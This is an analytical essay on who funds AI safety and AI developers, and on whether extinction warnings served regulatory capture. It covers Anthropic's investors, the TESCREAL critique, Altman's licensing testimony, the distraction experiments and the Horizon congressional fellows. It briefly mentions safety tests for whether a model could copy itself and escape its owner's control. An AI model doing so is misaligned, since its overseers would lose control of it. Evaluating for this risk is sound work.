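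Moskovitz also has little need for a windfall from Anthropic. His fortune, more than $12 billion in 2023, came mainly from Facebook, and in 2010 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of his wealth. He and Cari Tuna donate through the foundation Good Ventures, which follows Open Philanthropy's recommendations.

### Safety grants beside the developers' capital

By mid-2023, Open Philanthropy said it had given more than $300 million to work on the risks of advanced AI, in over 170 grants. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, puts the total since 2014 at $336 million and the spending in 2024 at about $50 million. These figures are rough and do not quite fit together, probably because people define "AI safety" differently. Tallinn gave at least $51 million in 2024 and more than $150 million over his lifetime. His Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed another $34 million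 in 2025, 86% of it to AI safety.

Longterm Wiki also estimates that Open Philanthropy's grants make up about 60% of the safety funding that comes from outside the AI companies, which implies that outside donors gave roughly $560 million in total over about a decade. FTX and Tallinn, two backers who feared AI, together invested the same amount in Anthropic over two funding rounds by the end of 2022.

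The estimate must leave something out. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from a research institute hostile to the movement, cites a Politico report of a single cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute worth $665 million. A gift that large lasts many years, and cryptocurrency can lose value before anyone sells it, but the gift shows how much the totals depend on what one counts.

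Governments began funding AI safety later than private donors did. In 2023, Britain announced an initial £100 million (about $125 million) for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, roughly two and a half times what the largest private donor spent in 2024. In the United States, the private funder Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, for research on safe AI systems. Public money weakens the complaint that a few billionaires pay for the whole field, although a government that recruits from that field may well listen to the same experts.

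Beside what the developers have raised, all of this is small. The table lists some of the money that went into Anthropic alone.

| Date | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Tallinn, with Moskovitz and others |
| 2022 | $580 million | Bankman-Fried and colleagues, with Tallinn and others |
| Early 2023 | $300 million | Google |
| September 2023 | Up to $4 billion | Amazon |
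| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | Investors who valued it at $61.5 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | Nvidia, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, BlackRock and others |
| November 2026 | Over $100 billion | Buyers of shares at the listing |

The investors change completely after the second row of the table, so any help safety donors gave Anthropic came by the end of 2022. The February 2026 round alone was more than 50 times the decade's estimated safety grants. Companies like Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which joined that round, had commercial reasons to invest, whatever they believed about AI's risk to humanity.

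Tallinn's investment in Anthropic could create a problem later. His paper gain on it is about 100 times everything he had given away. If he donates even a tenth of that gain, he could give more than four times what Open Philanthropy spent in its first decade in the field, and the recipients would owe their salaries to the success of a company they are supposed to watch.

### The TESCREAL paper

*The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, is the best-known attempt to explain why the same people fund both warnings about AI and its development. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, wrote it with Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to the movement they now attack. Gebru and Torres asked which ideas drive people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which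 usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They read the writings of leading figures, used press investigations of who funded whom, and drew on histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children.

Their acronym joins seven outlooks, which Globaia sets out in a guide to the paper:

- Transhumanists want to use technology to take human bodies and minds beyond their present limits.
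- Extropians, who organised in the late 1980s, add a libertarian faith in free markets and limitless growth.
- Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself in a runaway loop.
- Cosmists hope that our descendants, including digital minds, will spread through the universe and re-engineer it.
- Rationalists, the community around the website LessWrong, train themselves to reason better, and many have concluded that AI matters more than anything else.
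- Effective altruists try to calculate how to do the most good.
- Longtermists hold that the far future should weigh very heavily in our decisions because so many people may live in it.

Gebru and Torres argue that these outlooks descend from one another and share members. Nick Bostrom, for example, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, was active among the Extropians in the 1990s and helped to found longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these outlooks back to Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. They also argue that old attitudes survive, such as a preoccupation with IQ. For one example, they cite a system the Centre for Effective Altruism once tested for scoring people's likely value, partly by IQ, which rated work on AI highest and gave little credit for work on poverty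 or the climate.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* explains the funding by treating utopia and apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin", a phrase quoted by Jaiswal (2025). On this view, people who think AGI could bring paradise have a reason to build it, and people who think it could kill everyone have a reason to make sure the right team builds it first. Both groups therefore fund the race, and a company can call itself a safety organisation while it releases harmful products and gathers power. Gebru and Torres name Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, Marc Andreessen and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin as sources of the money. At Truthdig's 2023 event *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres added that the optimists and the "doomers" picture much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill us.

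Much of this is right about the early period. Gebru told the same audience that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism, and Anthropic's announcements support this. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk each funded both AI safety work and AI companies. The claim that these billionaires together gave "tens of billions" to the bundle, as Jaiswal reports it, is harder to accept, because known grants for AI safety total a small fraction of that. The figure makes sense only if it includes business investments or money meant for other causes.

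The genealogy is the weakest part. Huxley's belief in eugenics has no bearing on whether Tallinn's 2021 investment made AI more dangerous, or whether the danger is real. It might explain why some members of the movement hold ugly opinions about intelligence, which is a legitimate but separate complaint.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that the label groups Yudkowsky, who wants AI research paused indefinitely, with Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Both think that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours could spread across the stars. But Brennan thinks Torres wrongly infers the beliefs of everyone in a debate from the assumptions behind it. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest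 in becoming posthuman. Brennan also thinks the real dispute is about facts, because anyone who expected AI to wipe out humanity within 30 years would give it priority, whatever they thought about people in the distant future.

Gebru and Torres have an answer. They concede that many people working on AGI do not hold these views, and say only that the ideologies drive the race. That would be a claim about effects, which shared membership is not enough to establish. Moving from fearing AGI to building it also requires the belief behind Anthropic's "calculated bet", that a careful developer can make AGI safer. Amodei and, for a time, Tallinn accepted that belief. Yudkowsky starts from much the same premises but rejects it and supports a ban. The decision to finance a laboratory therefore depends on a judgement about strategy that the seven labels do not capture, and that judgement deserves the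 scrutiny.

The TESCREAL bundle of ideologies also can't explain why the AI race continues. Google, Amazon and the banks would keep investing for profit even if every longtermist lost interest.

By the same standard, the critics have interests too. Gebru founded DAIR, the institute whose web page promotes the paper, as a counterweight to large technology companies' influence on AI research. She said at the Truthdig event that the movement was preventing her from doing her job. Researchers like her would benefit if funders moved from AGI to the smaller, well-defined systems that she and Torres recommend. Torres has built much of a public career on criticising former colleagues. But readers can check most of their claims about money, and the claims about Anthropic's first investors are accurate.

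### Whether safety money sped up the companies

Tallinn doubted his investment in Anthropic from the start. He told Semafor that it was great to have a safety-focused company, but that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might make everybody hurry. By the spring of 2023, he thought his strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had asked laboratories in a letter to pause training more powerful systems for six months, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded did not sign it. He still considered Anthropic much more careful than its rivals, but said he was not sure "if anyone should be" doing such work.

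His regret is stronger evidence than a critic's accusation because he is criticising his own judgement and investments. But it does not establish how much difference the money made, which depends on what would have happened without it.

Safety donors' money may have made very little difference to Anthropic's 2021 funding round. Its founders had worked on GPT-3, then the most impressive language model in the world, and on the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size. Conventional investors would probably have funded such a team, and one of the participants, Schmidt, already came from the technology business. The FTX money probably made more difference, because few other investors would have put $500 million into a company of 40 people with no product on sale, before ChatGPT had shown what such products could earn. Google's $300 million came about a year later, and Amazon's billions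 later still. A reasonable guess is that Bankman-Fried brought Anthropic's large-scale training forward by several months, perhaps by a year.

That is not the same as speeding up AI by a year. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, with Microsoft's money behind it, set off the rush. Tallinn says Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but held it back to deal with safety concerns. In its first two years, Anthropic may have added little to the pressure on other companies. It added much more once Amazon and Google had paid for it to compete at full scale, but by then safety donors no longer decided anything.

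The longer chain of events is more damaging to the safety donors. Early backing for DeepMind helped alarm the founders of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy then supported OpenAI to make it safer, and some of the OpenAI researchers most worried about safety left to found Anthropic with money from people who shared their concerns. At each step, the participants had a plausible reason to think a better laboratory was needed. The result was three leading developers where there might have been one or two, and each has to watch what the others release.

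Defenders reply that if a careful developer had not taken this position, a careless one would have. They can cite some evidence from Anthropic, which developed "constitutional AI", a method of training a model to follow written principles, and supported government oversight of the industry when the company was smaller and had less to lose from it. Its staff can also test safety methods on the most capable models, which an outside nonprofit usually cannot do. These benefits might justify speeding up AI development by a few months.

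The defence works only if careful investors keep some control over the company, or at least keep careless money out. Tallinn planned to displace such money, but a company that needs tens of billions of dollars can take his $60 million first and everybody else's afterwards. An early investor could have asked for a veto over the size of training runs, or for a binding promise to stop if others stopped. Tallinn instead argued for a trusted director and hoped that would be enough. Two years later, he could not get the company to sign a letter.

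## The 2023 extinction statement and the proposal to license AI developers

On May 16, 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US government to license them in testimony before a Senate subcommittee. Two weeks later he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics cited both events to accuse the leading companies of frightening the public to obtain rules that would keep out their competitors. This version of the capture charge is easier to examine than most because critics identified the rule, the winners and the losers.

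### What Altman asked for

When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were in charge, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Developers would have to run safety tests before releasing a model, for example to check whether it could copy itself and escape its owner's control. Independent experts would audit the results.

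Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models would need a licence. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the computing power used to train a model, but he preferred one based on what the model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had in mind future systems approaching AGI, and that existing models did not need a licensing agency. Licensing on those terms would have placed little burden on OpenAI at first.

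The witnesses' views on licensing did not depend simply on whether they represented a large company. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who complained that OpenAI was now largely beholden to Microsoft, also supported licensing. He wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines, and an agency that could recall a product after release. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a much older company than OpenAI, resisted creating a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

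At the hearing, Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman said it might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus agreed and added regulatory capture as a risk. Altman was less worried that only a small number of companies could build the most advanced models. He told Senator Cory Booker that this had dangers but also benefits, because a regulator would have fewer companies to watch. That is a reasonable point about oversight, but it also suited OpenAI, which expected to be one of those companies.

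Altman also told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI and earned only enough for health insurance. He therefore had less to gain financially than most chief executives, but he still had an interest in his company's power and success.

At the hearing, Altman did not take an obvious opportunity to promote fear of extinction. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and asked him about his biggest nightmare. Altman gave a mostly hopeful account of the future of work. He said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus pointed out that he had not named his worst fear.

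### The statement and its signatories

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. On the page for its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center said it wanted to show that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously.

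Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with Stuart Russell and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Meta's leaders did not sign. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face, which distributes open models.

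Some of these absences fit the capture argument. Meta and Hugging Face had the most to lose from rules against open-weight models, and their leaders did not sign a statement that might encourage such rules. But people who think the risk is imaginary would also refuse to sign, and Amazon's absence has no obvious connection with open models.

The 2023 extinction statement proposes no policy. A signatory could want licences, a ban on further development or just more research. The claim that it was a campaign for licensing therefore requires evidence that the executives who signed it, or lawmakers, used it that way.

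### The accusations

In September 2023, the investor Bill Gurley showed an audience a headline about Altman's testimony and said that established AI companies were spreading a negative message about open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat" (Fortune, 2023). Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and once taught Altman at Stanford, went further that October. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes him as saying that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open source. He called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation, but supported what he called thoughtful regulation.

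On October 29, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post that DailyAI reproduced. He told Hinton and Bengio that they were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to ban open research, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). In Yandle's terms, LeCun saw the three executives as bootleggers and the two professors as Baptists, so he made the motive claim about the executives but only the effect claim about the professors.

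Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, which was hard to reconcile with a conspiracy of big technology companies. His departure is good evidence that he was sincere. He was already an emeritus professor, so he gave up less than a younger researcher would have, but he had no product to protect and nothing obvious to gain from a licence. His departure is not evidence of Altman's motives.

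Ryan Calo, a law professor who specialises in AI, made a more careful accusation in Undark. He knew many of the signatories and thought most were sincerely worried, but he also thought a public preoccupation with extinction would help the industry, both because "doomsaying is great marketing" and because discussing a hypothetical disaster costs a company much less than repairing biased products or compensating displaced workers.

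Several of the accusers had interests of their own. LeCun worked for Meta, which released open-weight models, and Gurley made his living investing in companies that such rules might burden. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of corporate figures whose complaints about capture seem to serve their own business, citing LeCun and Andreessen among their examples.

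But the charge about open source gets some support from OpenAI itself. Fortune quotes a company representative who said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its models openly because powerful ones could do great harm. The representative also admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". OpenAI thus had a commercial reason to keep its own models closed before it asked for any rules, though this doesn't prove that it wanted the law to close everyone else's.

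### How a licence could protect established companies

A licensing requirement can protect large companies even if nobody intends it to. It forbids developers to train or sell certain models without government approval, and to get approval they have to pay for tests, auditors, lawyers and security. Many of these costs are about the same for a developer with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million.

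If a licence cost every developer $2 million a year, a firm with $10 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on the licence, while a firm with $50 billion would spend 0.004%. If both sold subscriptions for $240 a year, the licence would cost the small firm $48 per customer and the large firm about one cent. If the small firm had been making a profit of $1 million, it would now lose $1 million, and it could raise its prices, look for a buyer or close. The large firm could recover the cost by charging each customer a cent more, and might be able to raise its prices much further if the small firm closed.

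If the law exempted firms earning less than $50 million, the small firm would pay nothing, and the unfairness at the bottom of the market would disappear. But a challenger earning $100 million would still pay 2% of its revenue, 500 times the large firm's share. The exemption would also discourage firms just below the threshold from growing, because a firm that increased its revenue from $49 million to $50 million would earn an extra $1 million but have to pay $2 million for a licence.

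Altman suggested requiring licences only above a threshold of computing power or capability. If training a model above that threshold costs $200 million, a $2 million licence adds only 1%. A start-up that cannot raise $200 million could not compete at that level even if no licence were required. Elon Musk made a similar point in reply to Ng, saying that the risk came from supercomputers costing billions and "not some startup in a garage".

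Delay could cost the start-up more than the fee. Suppose approval takes six months and the start-up's investors expect a return of 15% a year. Waiting would cost the start-up about $15 million on its $200 million, more than seven times the fee. An established company also has to wait for approval of its new model, but it can keep selling the old one. It may also know the officials and have helped to design the tests. Blumenthal warned that even a new agency would need its own scientific experts, or the companies would "run circles" around it.

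The threshold would also need regular revision. Altman acknowledged that more efficient algorithms would change how much computing power a dangerous model requires. A threshold based on computing power would therefore eventually miss dangerous models if lawmakers never updated it. If they based it on capability instead, ordinary developers would eventually cross it as training became cheaper.

A licence that required developers to be able to recall a model, as Marcus wanted, would in effect ban them from releasing the weights of any model that needs a licence. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users, correct faults and switch the model off if it loses its licence, but an open-weight developer, however well funded, can do none of these things to the copies that other people hold.

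This could hurt small firms that need no licence themselves. For example, a start-up with $10 million in annual revenue might spend $500,000 a year running a free model from Meta. If Meta stopped releasing new versions and the start-up had to buy access to a closed model for $1.5 million a year, its costs would rise by $1 million, or 10% of its revenue, and the closed developer would gain a customer. Ng and LeCun's argument is strongest here, because an exemption for small developers would not help small firms that use other companies' models.

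Safety advocates can reply that they worry about open weights for the same reason. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, being unable to recall it is a serious danger. Whether restricting open weights is regulatory capture or prudence therefore depends on how dangerous the models are, which evidence about market shares cannot settle. Congress never created the licensing agency Altman proposed, so nobody can observe which firms it would have driven out.

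### What the companies lobbied for

Critics on the left thought the industry would use talk of extinction to escape regulation. Calo predicted vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. Ng, by contrast, predicted licences strict enough to crush small developers. A company might want weak rules for itself and strict ones for others, but the same law can hardly be too weak to constrain the firms it covers and also strict enough to crush them.

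OpenAI's conduct in Europe fits Calo's account better. While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Altman warned that OpenAI would leave if regulation became too burdensome. A columnist in The Nation asked why he would threaten this if AI was so dangerous, and noted that his licensing plan would protect incumbents. Altman could consistently have wanted strict rules for future systems and light ones for present products. But that combination was also the most profitable one for OpenAI in 2023, because its products were already on sale and the strict rules would come later.

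Other AI companies also fought European proposals to regulate general-purpose AI, meaning models such as GPT-4 that can do many tasks. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about this kind of pressure in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and other civil society groups, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of those who discussed the content of policy feared that the industry would get rules that were too weak, or none. One European researcher described attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Another expert worried that duties would shift from the companies that develop models to the businesses that use them.

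This only partly matches Gurley and LeCun's account. A company trying to destroy open source would oppose a wider exemption for it. But shifting duties to business customers would protect large developers while burdening many smaller firms. This would be a form of capture through weakening a law, which Stigler's followers can easily miss if they look only for barriers to entry.

The interviews show what informed outsiders believed, but 17 are too few to measure how common each tactic was. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, but they were uneasy about the level of influence. Experts raised agenda-setting, the power to decide which questions lawmakers discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them.

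OpenAI also opposed a California safety bill in 2024, as did Google and Meta. Together with the European threat, this suggests that OpenAI supported regulation in general but disliked most of the binding rules that legislators wrote. It may want a reputation for responsibility more than a licensing system that shuts out its rivals. A company can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, but a sincere supporter of licensing would be expected to back some binding version of it when the chance arose.

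### The executives who dismissed the danger

In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely checked the public statements of the leaders of the world's most valuable technology companies and found that Musk was the only current leader who had explicitly said that AI could threaten human existence. If fear of extinction were good for business, we would expect most technology executives to spread it.

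The others were mostly dismissive or silent. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called it "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven when a reporter raised the subject. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but avoided the question of extinction. Sundar Pichai of Google was harder to classify, because he had once mentioned in an interview that humanity might lose control of the technology, before the conversation turned to disinformation and fake images.

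Nvidia is the hardest example for the critics to explain. It is arguably the biggest winner from the AI boom, since its value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. During that time, its chief executive was telling people not to worry. Zuckerberg evidently regarded talk of extinction as a threat to his business. Lovely cites a report that in 2014 he privately urged Musk to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

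These statements refute the claim that "Big Tech" as a whole invented the danger to make money. They are weaker evidence against a narrower claim about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, whose leaders did warn of extinction. Unlike Apple or Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were young, lost money and had to persuade investors and rare specialists that they were building something of historic importance. Meta wanted to give models away and Nvidia wanted to sell chips to everybody, so the same message could be profitable for OpenAI and bad for Nvidia.

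The timing of Altman's remarks is evidence for both sides. He called superhuman AI a grave threat in February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI existed, so he did not make up the fear to promote the company. In June of that year he joked that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. By November 2023 he was saying that humanity would not go extinct and was heading for the "best world ever". In an essay published in September 2024, he did not mention extinction and named disruption to jobs as the only specific drawback of AI.

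A reader of Lovely's article thought Altman seemed to have used the danger to attract money and support, then dropped it once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely largely accepted that possibility, although he guessed that Altman had believed his own warnings in 2015. Altman may also have changed his mind as he saw how the models behaved. The change in his message counts against the idea that talk of extinction was still useful to OpenAI in 2024, when it had plenty of investors and faced real legislation. If the warnings helped the company, they probably helped most in its early years.

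An employee at a leading laboratory told Lovely that the founders' concern was usually genuine, even in very private conversations. Judging the motive claim requires this kind of evidence, but the source is an anonymous insider who may own shares in the company. Lovely's findings therefore narrow the motive claim to a few people and an earlier period, but don't establish whether it is true of them.

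### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Calo and other critics also accuse the companies of drawing attention away from the harm that AI already does, which is a version of the effect claim. The editors of *Nature* made the same complaint in June 2023, a few weeks after the statement. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their call to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

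In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to keep asking for more research instead of denying the evidence directly, and other industries copied the tactic. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies do something new by exaggerating a future danger so that present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small.

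Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the order of events in Europe. The European Commission's 2021 list of AI risks did not include the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech and then praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He thinks executives more likely noticed a useful story and exploited it than agreed on a plan in secret.

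The sequence of events suggests, but does not show, that fear of extinction made von der Leyen want a weaker law. Fear of losing investment to the United States would also explain it, and Altman had threatened to leave Europe over the law. Kayser-Bril also cites the March 2023 letter asking for a pause as a sign of duplicity, since none of the executives who signed it stopped work. That charge may be fair to Musk, but Anthropic and the other laboratories that Tallinn had funded did not sign the letter, so it can hardly have been the strategy of the whole industry.

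The comparison with tobacco also overlooks an important difference. Cigarette makers cast doubt on the danger of their product to prevent regulation, while an executive who says his product might kill everyone invites it and has to hope that lawmakers will choose the kind he prefers. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry never risked this. He presents it as proof of how radical the strategy is, but it could equally mean that the executives believed what they said and were not following a strategy.

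Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divided the distraction argument into its premises and tested each one. In their version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. Another premise is that these effects distract people from present harms.

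They accept that investment soared. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. They also accept that executives are prominent in the debate, but point out that executives have long been prominent in debates about their industries and have usually played down the risks. They found little sign that companies' messages consistently focused on the future. For instance, when Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Pichai called the results unacceptable and Google withdrew the feature.

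Swoboda and colleagues' best example from legislation is California governor Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The researchers conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but they concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about present harms might spend money on removing bias from training data, which would do little to prevent extinction.

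The analysis by Swoboda and colleagues is useful because critics must explain how the distraction happens in order to answer it, but several of its replies are weaker than they seem. Work on present harms could have grown since 2023 and still be smaller than it would have been without the extinction debate. One governor's decisions are weak evidence about other governments, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that Britain's AI Safety Summit emphasised extinction. They also rely on an earlier analysis of search trends and funding for AI ethics groups to show that interest in present harms held steady or grew. Risto Uuk, one of the team, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so readers have reason to check the choice of examples. They can do so because the argument is set out in full.

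Calo had anticipated the reply that society can deal with both problems. He agreed that it could in theory, but said that money and attention are limited in practice, and that the signatories had acknowledged this by using the word "priority". Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, mentioned misinformation and malicious use when he released the statement, and said that the world had to deal with immediate risks as well. But saying so does not commit money or attention to those risks, so it does not answer Calo's objection.

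In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three online experiments testing whether talk of existential risk distracts ordinary people from AI's immediate harms. They recruited 10,800 participants in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

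One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

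The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If people have a fixed amount of worry, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table gives the changes among people who read the extinction headlines.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted P value |
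|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, scale of 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, scale of 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, scale of 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, scale of 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, scale of 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values because researchers who test many hypotheses will find some apparent effects by chance. Only the first result in the table is clearly distinguishable from chance, and it goes against the distraction argument, since people became slightly more worried about immediate harms. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second study favours the critics. Its P value was just above the usual cut-off of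 0.05, and the fall did not reappear in the larger third study. People in that study thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make readers forget about bias or lost jobs. But participants read a handful of headlines once, which is very different from following years of news coverage. They could also rate every danger highly, whereas a minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with a fixed budget must choose which dangers to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

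Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives an example of a problem that institutions might neglect even though the public still cares about it. In his example, an AI system rejects a job application for reasons that correlate with the applicant's race or sex. The system has not malfunctioned or been hacked, and the applicant may never learn why she was rejected. A government that tests models only for visible failures could certify this one as safe. Deepak P. wants developers to disclose their training data and the aims they set for the system, and to explain individual decisions. He found hardly any such demands in the safety initiatives of 2023.

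His argument that the safety debate had already changed the AI Act is less convincing, because it relies on the wording of a December 2023 press release. The law's provisions would be better evidence, as would a count of the hours and money that governments spent on each kind of risk before and after the statement.

Altman's hearing is a small sample of how legislators spent their time just before the statement. They asked about manipulated elections, the survival of local newspapers, privacy, children, and AI's performance in languages other than English. Even Blumenthal, who had brought up the threat to humanity's existence, said his biggest nightmare was the effect on jobs.

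## Donors who pay for congressional staff, journalists and videos

Five months after Altman asked senators to license AI developers, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that the largest donor to AI safety was paying the salaries of people who worked on AI in senators' offices. His investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), gave critics their most detailed evidence for the selection claim. Critics have since made the same complaint about grants to journalists, payments to YouTube creators and the publicity around Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026.

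### Horizon's fellows in Washington

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a nonprofit pay someone to work in Congress or a federal agency. In 2022, Open Philanthropy incubated a fellowship on this model and put almost $3 million into its first class. The programme then became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained how it works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows, most of them specialists in AI or biotechnology, get about ten weeks of part-time training and then talk to offices that might want them. If a fellow and an office agree, Horizon pays the fellow to work there for a year or two. Most earned $105,000 a year, far less than a technology company would pay.

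Bordelon found more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired Altman's hearing and was now proposing to license AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

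Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that experts paid by Open Philanthropy would steer Congress away from addressing biased systems and privacy and towards a licence that only a few companies could obtain. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That goes too far, because the money came from a foundation, not a developer. But the foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, owned Anthropic shares. He told Bordelon that any returns on them would go to his philanthropy.

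Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while it was paying them. Zwetsloot said Horizon did not pursue policy goals, direct fellows to particular offices or screen them for belief in long-term AI risk. However, Open Philanthropy wrote on a web page in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also promised ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview.

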